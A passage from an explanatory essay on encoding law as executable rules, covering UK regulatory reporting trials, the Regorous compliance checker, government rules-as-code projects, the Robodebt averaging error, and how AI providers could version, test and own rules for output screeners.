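These are projections from a small survey and the team's own estimates of efficiency. The survey figures exclude the banks' technology costs, and the model excludes what regulators would spend on writing the code. The assessment also mentions savings of £680 million to £1.8 billion a year if UK banks used the approach for all their reporting worldwide, but the team extrapolated that range from mortgages and calls such extrapolation unwise.

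The findings on feasibility were mixed. In six weeks, the team built a vocabulary of 160 definitions for ten mortgage reports that had used 860, but no firm had tried it on live data. No existing product for writing the rules met all the requirements, which included open standards and code that a lawyer could verify. Financial accounts looked harder than mortgages, partly because the team couldn't code some definitions unambiguously and partly because accountants adjust totals by hand.

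An independent review, summarised in the FCA's *PA Consulting Digital Regulatory Reporting Review Phase 1 and 2*, advised building a dictionary of precisely defined terms first and waiting before choosing a tool for executable rules. The regulators planned to examine the legal implications of writing reporting instructions as code, according to the Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2*. Four years later, the Bank of England and FCA's *Transforming Data Collection* (2024) mentioned instructions in code only as something the FCA might provide in the long term.

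ISDA's code got further than the UK project, and the FCA assessment helps explain why. Derivatives already had a widely used data standard. The UK firms surveyed reported their derivatives to seven jurisdictions on average, so they could reuse the same work many times. Regulators were also rewriting their rules, so banks had to pay for new systems anyway.

A provider that encodes one statute for one country is like the mortgage lender in the first row of the table. Encoding becomes worthwhile sooner if the provider can reuse predicates, such as "the image shows a swastika", across several countries.

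### A compliance checker built on defeasible logic

Regorous, a program from the Australian research institute NICTA, checks a company's procedures before anybody follows them. It uses an early relative of DDL that includes the ⊗ operator. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* describes how it works:

1. List every path through the procedure.
2. At each step, add the step's effects to the known facts.
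3. Work out which duties these facts create.
4. Record whether each duty is fulfilled, violated or still pending, and whether anything has compensated for a violation.

Suppose a phone company acknowledges complaints by email within two working days, but passes any complaint that mentions a lawyer straight to its legal department. On the second path, nobody acknowledges the complaint. Regorous would report that path, the step where the duty was violated, and the rule that imposed the duty.

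In mid-2012, the developers tested Regorous on the complaint-handling section of a new Australian telecommunications code, a few months before the code took effect. They translated the section by hand into 176 rules with 223 predicates. The translation used every feature of the logic, but it needed only seven priorities and two compensations. They then worked with staff from a company subject to the code to draw diagrams of how the company handled complaints. The largest diagram had 41 tasks, and checking it took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

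Regorous found several places where the company's procedures would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its analysts, who confirmed they were genuine. The company then changed its procedures. Most experiments on legal formalization have no such result from a working business. However, the developers evaluated their own program at a single company and did not report how many violations it missed or how many of its warnings were wrong.

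People also had to describe what each task does, and Regorous relies on those descriptions. If an employee ignores the procedure, the approved diagram is no evidence of compliance. The same problem arises with an AI agent, because nobody can list all its possible paths in advance. The developer also proposes having Regorous read a log and recalculate the duties after each event, which suits agents better. An agent's tool calls could supply that log.

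### Rules as code in government

Governments have experimented with machine-readable rules mostly for benefits, taxes and permits. In 2018, New Zealand's Better Rules project brought policy staff, lawyers and programmers together for three weeks to work on existing laws, including one that gives low-income homeowners a rebate on local property tax. The group agreed on definitions, drew decision diagrams and wrote code from them.

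The project's main idea was to write a law and its code at the same time. A programmer who finds a missing case can then ask the drafters to fix the text before it becomes law. The UK team argued for having regulators write the code for the same reason, because changing a published rule requires a slow formal procedure.

In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales published its community gaming regulation, which covers raffles and similar fundraising games, together with a machine-readable version. An online questionnaire uses the code to tell charities and clubs whether they need a permit. The rules are few and narrow, and users answer the factual questions themselves.

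France has much longer experience. Its tax authority calculates income tax with a program in M, a language it designed for this purpose in 1990. Merigoux, one of the creators of Catala, helped build a modern replacement for the software that translates M into executable code, and the team checked it against the authority's confidential test cases. The authority has since worked with Catala's developers on a version of the calculation in Catala. Testing against cases with known results is stronger evidence than a demonstration, though the expected results can still reflect the authority's mistakes about the law.

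Other European governments have focused on how ministries write new laws. Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to consider whether a bill suits digital administration, for instance whether its rules are clear and its terms consistent with other laws. Germany introduced a similar check in 2023. Neither country requires ministries to publish code. Clearer criteria make a law easier to automate, but they can also remove the discretion officials need for unusual cases.

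These projects have shown that officials and programmers can produce working code for narrow laws. Their supporters also expect fewer disputes, faster changes and better-drafted statutes. Testing those expectations would require comparing real decisions before and after adoption, which is a much larger task than building a prototype.

### Where Robodebt went wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme was used to make real decisions. At its height, the automated system started about 20,000 cases of possible overpayment a week, roughly as many as officials had previously looked into in a year. Its errors could have come from the code, the data or the reading of the law.

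As a simplified example, suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income. Benefits depend on the income in each fortnight, and in this example they fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

The tax office's record shows A$13,000 for the year. Robodebt divided such totals by 26, which gives A$500 a fortnight. The woman therefore appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The system calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, although she owes nothing.

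The code's arithmetic and the tax record are both correct, but the record gives her income for the year, while the legal test is her income in each fortnight. Some debts did result from bad data, for example when the system counted one employer twice because its name was written in two different ways. The main fault was the legal assumption that an average proves what somebody earned in a particular fortnight unless that person can show otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

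A formal rule based on the statute might have exposed that assumption, which better programming would not have corrected. Such a rule needs a value for the predicate "income in this fortnight", which the government didn't have for many people. A system that distinguished "unknown" from a number would have sent these cases to an official. Robodebt instead guessed the value and treated the guess as a fact. A screener that requires a language model to answer yes or no can make the same mistake.

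Management was also at fault. Government lawyers had correctly advised in 2014 that debts based only on averages did not fit the legislation, but the government never made that reading a condition for running the program. The scheme went ahead, and the government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019. In 2023, a royal commission severely criticised officials and ministers.

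### From trade reports to chatbots

DRR receives a trade whose amount, date and parties the bank has already recorded. Regorous receives tasks that people have described, and the permit questionnaire receives its users' answers. None of these systems has to interpret a paragraph or determine whether an image serves teaching. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how accurately a screener would judge a chatbot's text, where a language model has to supply the facts.

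The evidence applies better to agents, because a proposal to delete an invoice has a document number and a date, much like a trade report. But the agent's provider would still need its own equivalent of ISDA's vocabulary, since one shop's database may store an invoice date where another stores a delivery date.

How organisations maintain their rules is useful for text as well. A provider could keep a record like this for each rule, here for the worksheet's exception:

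| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | teaching ⇒ P(show) |
| Source | Section 86, paragraph 4 of the German Criminal Code, which section 86a borrows |
| Reading | The material must help pupils understand the symbol, so decoration is not enough |
| Version | The dates between which this text and this reading applied |
| Tests | The history worksheet passes, the street stickers don't, and the maths worksheet goes to a person |
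| Owner | The lawyer who approved the reading and can suspend the rule |

The reading in the table is invented, and another lawyer might reject it. The copyright experiment showed that even experienced coders often disagree about what a provision means, so providers have good reason to agree on readings together, as the banks do. But a group of AI companies would have an interest in lenient readings, so a regulator or an outside lawyer should review them, as the Ontario commission is doing with ISDA's code.

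Rules need versions because a complaint may arrive long after the output. If the screener stores the rule's version with each verdict, the provider can establish which interpretation it used at the time.

Testing takes more work for text than for trades. A few facts can cover a rule's conditions, but the same unlawful statement can be worded in many ways, so a provider needs many examples for each predicate as well as tests of the rule itself. The provider can also run its old and new systems side by side, as most of the banks did in trials of about three months. A lawyer then needs to look first at the outputs on which the two systems disagree. Outputs that both systems pass also need spot checks, since both may miss the same violations.

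A rule's owner needs the authority to stop it as well as the duty to maintain it. In the Robodebt scheme, lawyers documented the problem before the system started, but people still received debt demands for years. If a court rejects the provider's reading of "teaching", the owner should be able to switch that rule to escalation the same day, without first persuading the team that built it.
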